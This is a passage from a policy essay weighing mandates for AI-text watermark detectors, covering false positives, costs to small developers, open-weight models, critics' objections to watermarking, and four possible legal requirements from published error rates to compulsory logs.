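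Knott and colleagues say in the 2024 article that the main focus should be on minimising false positives and checking that they don't fall more heavily on some groups. That seems right for schools. A mandate should first cap false positives, because if it set only a minimum detection rate, the easiest way for providers to meet it would be to flag more text of every kind, including text written by people.

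Institutions can also limit what a positive result leads to. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026), drawing on reporting by Inside Higher Ed, reports that Yale, Vanderbilt, Johns Hopkins and Indiana discourage or ban using a detector's output as the only evidence of cheating. At least a dozen universities have switched off Turnitin's AI detector, citing false positives and bias against non-native writers. These decisions concern detectors that judge style, but a rule against using a detector's result as the only evidence makes equal sense for watermarks.

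Negative results can mislead people too. Once readers know that the big companies mark their text, they may trust unmarked text more than they should. The 2024 article proposes that media companies tell users whenever their detection isn't working properly. An endpoint can give a similar warning by listing the models it doesn't cover.

### What would it cost small developers?

Knott and colleagues suggest that companies could recover some of the cost by showing advertisements next to the detector. They also suggest that small companies could build on open-source tools and that governments could pay for research. The advertising idea looks weak, since few teachers would want to paste students' work into an ad-funded page. The open-source suggestion has held up better, because anyone can now download a watermarking tool and its detector for free.

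Running the test is cheap, but measuring error rates in many languages, answering complaints and vetting users cost more. A small company has fewer customers to spread those costs over. Some products are also hard to fit into any marking scheme. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) gives the example of automated fact-checking, in which editors and a model revise a text repeatedly. It argues that tracking the origin of each part isn't feasible in that process, and that the AI Act's exemption for assistive tools doesn't apply.

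Open-weight models are the hardest case because users can remove the watermark. The 2024 article recommends stopping developers from releasing the most capable new models in this form. That would help detection, but it would seriously harm researchers and small companies that depend on open models, and people would keep the ones they have already downloaded. Better text detection alone doesn't justify a ban, though the other risks the article cites might.

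### Does a mandate spoil the writing?

Some critics object to the watermark whether or not anyone checks for it, as Gruber does in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* complains that AI companies see words as interchangeable.

Masnick isn't very worried about this, because people who have a model write for them have already let it choose the words. In the tests on ordinary prose, readers noticed no loss of quality, which supports his view. Some watermarks have slightly lowered models' scores on maths and programming, so a mandate should allow exemptions for work that must be exact, as the EU's does for code.

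The objection doesn't apply to logs, because they don't change the model's words. The rule that Knott and colleagues proposed doesn't require a particular method, so a developer that cared about word choice could use a log without a watermark. Companies that sign the EU's code don't have that option.

### Four possible mandates

| Mandate | What the developer must do | What has to be true to justify it |
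|---|---|---|
| Published error rates | Test its detector and publish the results | People use the detector, or soon will |
| Detector for vetted users | Give access to schools, newsrooms and researchers | These readers need to know a text's origin, and the provider can tell them something that classifiers can't |
| Public detector | Answer anyone's query | Ordinary readers need to know too, and right answers help them more than wrong ones hurt |
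| Compulsory log with dates | Store the model's output and report when it produced a match | Watermarks miss too much, dates matter, and together these outweigh the loss of privacy |

Requiring developers to publish their detectors' error rates relies on the least demanding assumptions. It makes sense even if Masnick is right that readers have little need for a detector, because a school that knows how often the tool errs has less excuse for treating its results as proof. The rates should cover different lengths, subjects and languages, as well as edited text. On its own, though, this requirement would favor companies that offer no detector, because they would have nothing to publish.

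If developers had to provide a detector only to vetted users, supporters of the requirement would have to show a need only among those users. Teachers, editors and researchers clearly need one, although the case weakens if commercial classifiers keep improving. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's staff discussed offering the company's withheld detector directly to educators, so the company saw limited access as a possible compromise. A law would still have to give people accused of using AI a way to repeat the check.

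Requiring a public detector needs more justification. The general right to know that the group defended in its July 2023 report would justify one. The food-label argument justifies one only where ordinary people have a stake in the answer, like a patient reading a doctor's advice. Either way, the benefits have to exceed the harm from misread results. They are more likely to do so if the law allows only yes-or-no answers, sets a minimum text length and caps false positives. 凤凰网 reported in August that Anthropic planned a free interface through which users and third parties could check text. By December, Anthropic had opened its detector only to approved organisations, so companies may take a while to widen access without a legal requirement.

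Compulsory logging is the hardest requirement to justify, because the provider would have to store the conversations of everyone who uses the model, and nearly all of them have deceived nobody. A log does have advantages. It can identify some paraphrased text that a watermark misses, and its dates can clear a student whose essay is older than the matching output. But Knott and colleagues treated a log as one method that a developer could choose, so their argument for a reliable detector doesn't show that every developer should have to keep a log. A legislature that cares mainly about clearing innocent people could instead require only that providers that already keep conversations search them when an accused person asks, and report the date of any match. Providers wouldn't have to store anything more than they already do.
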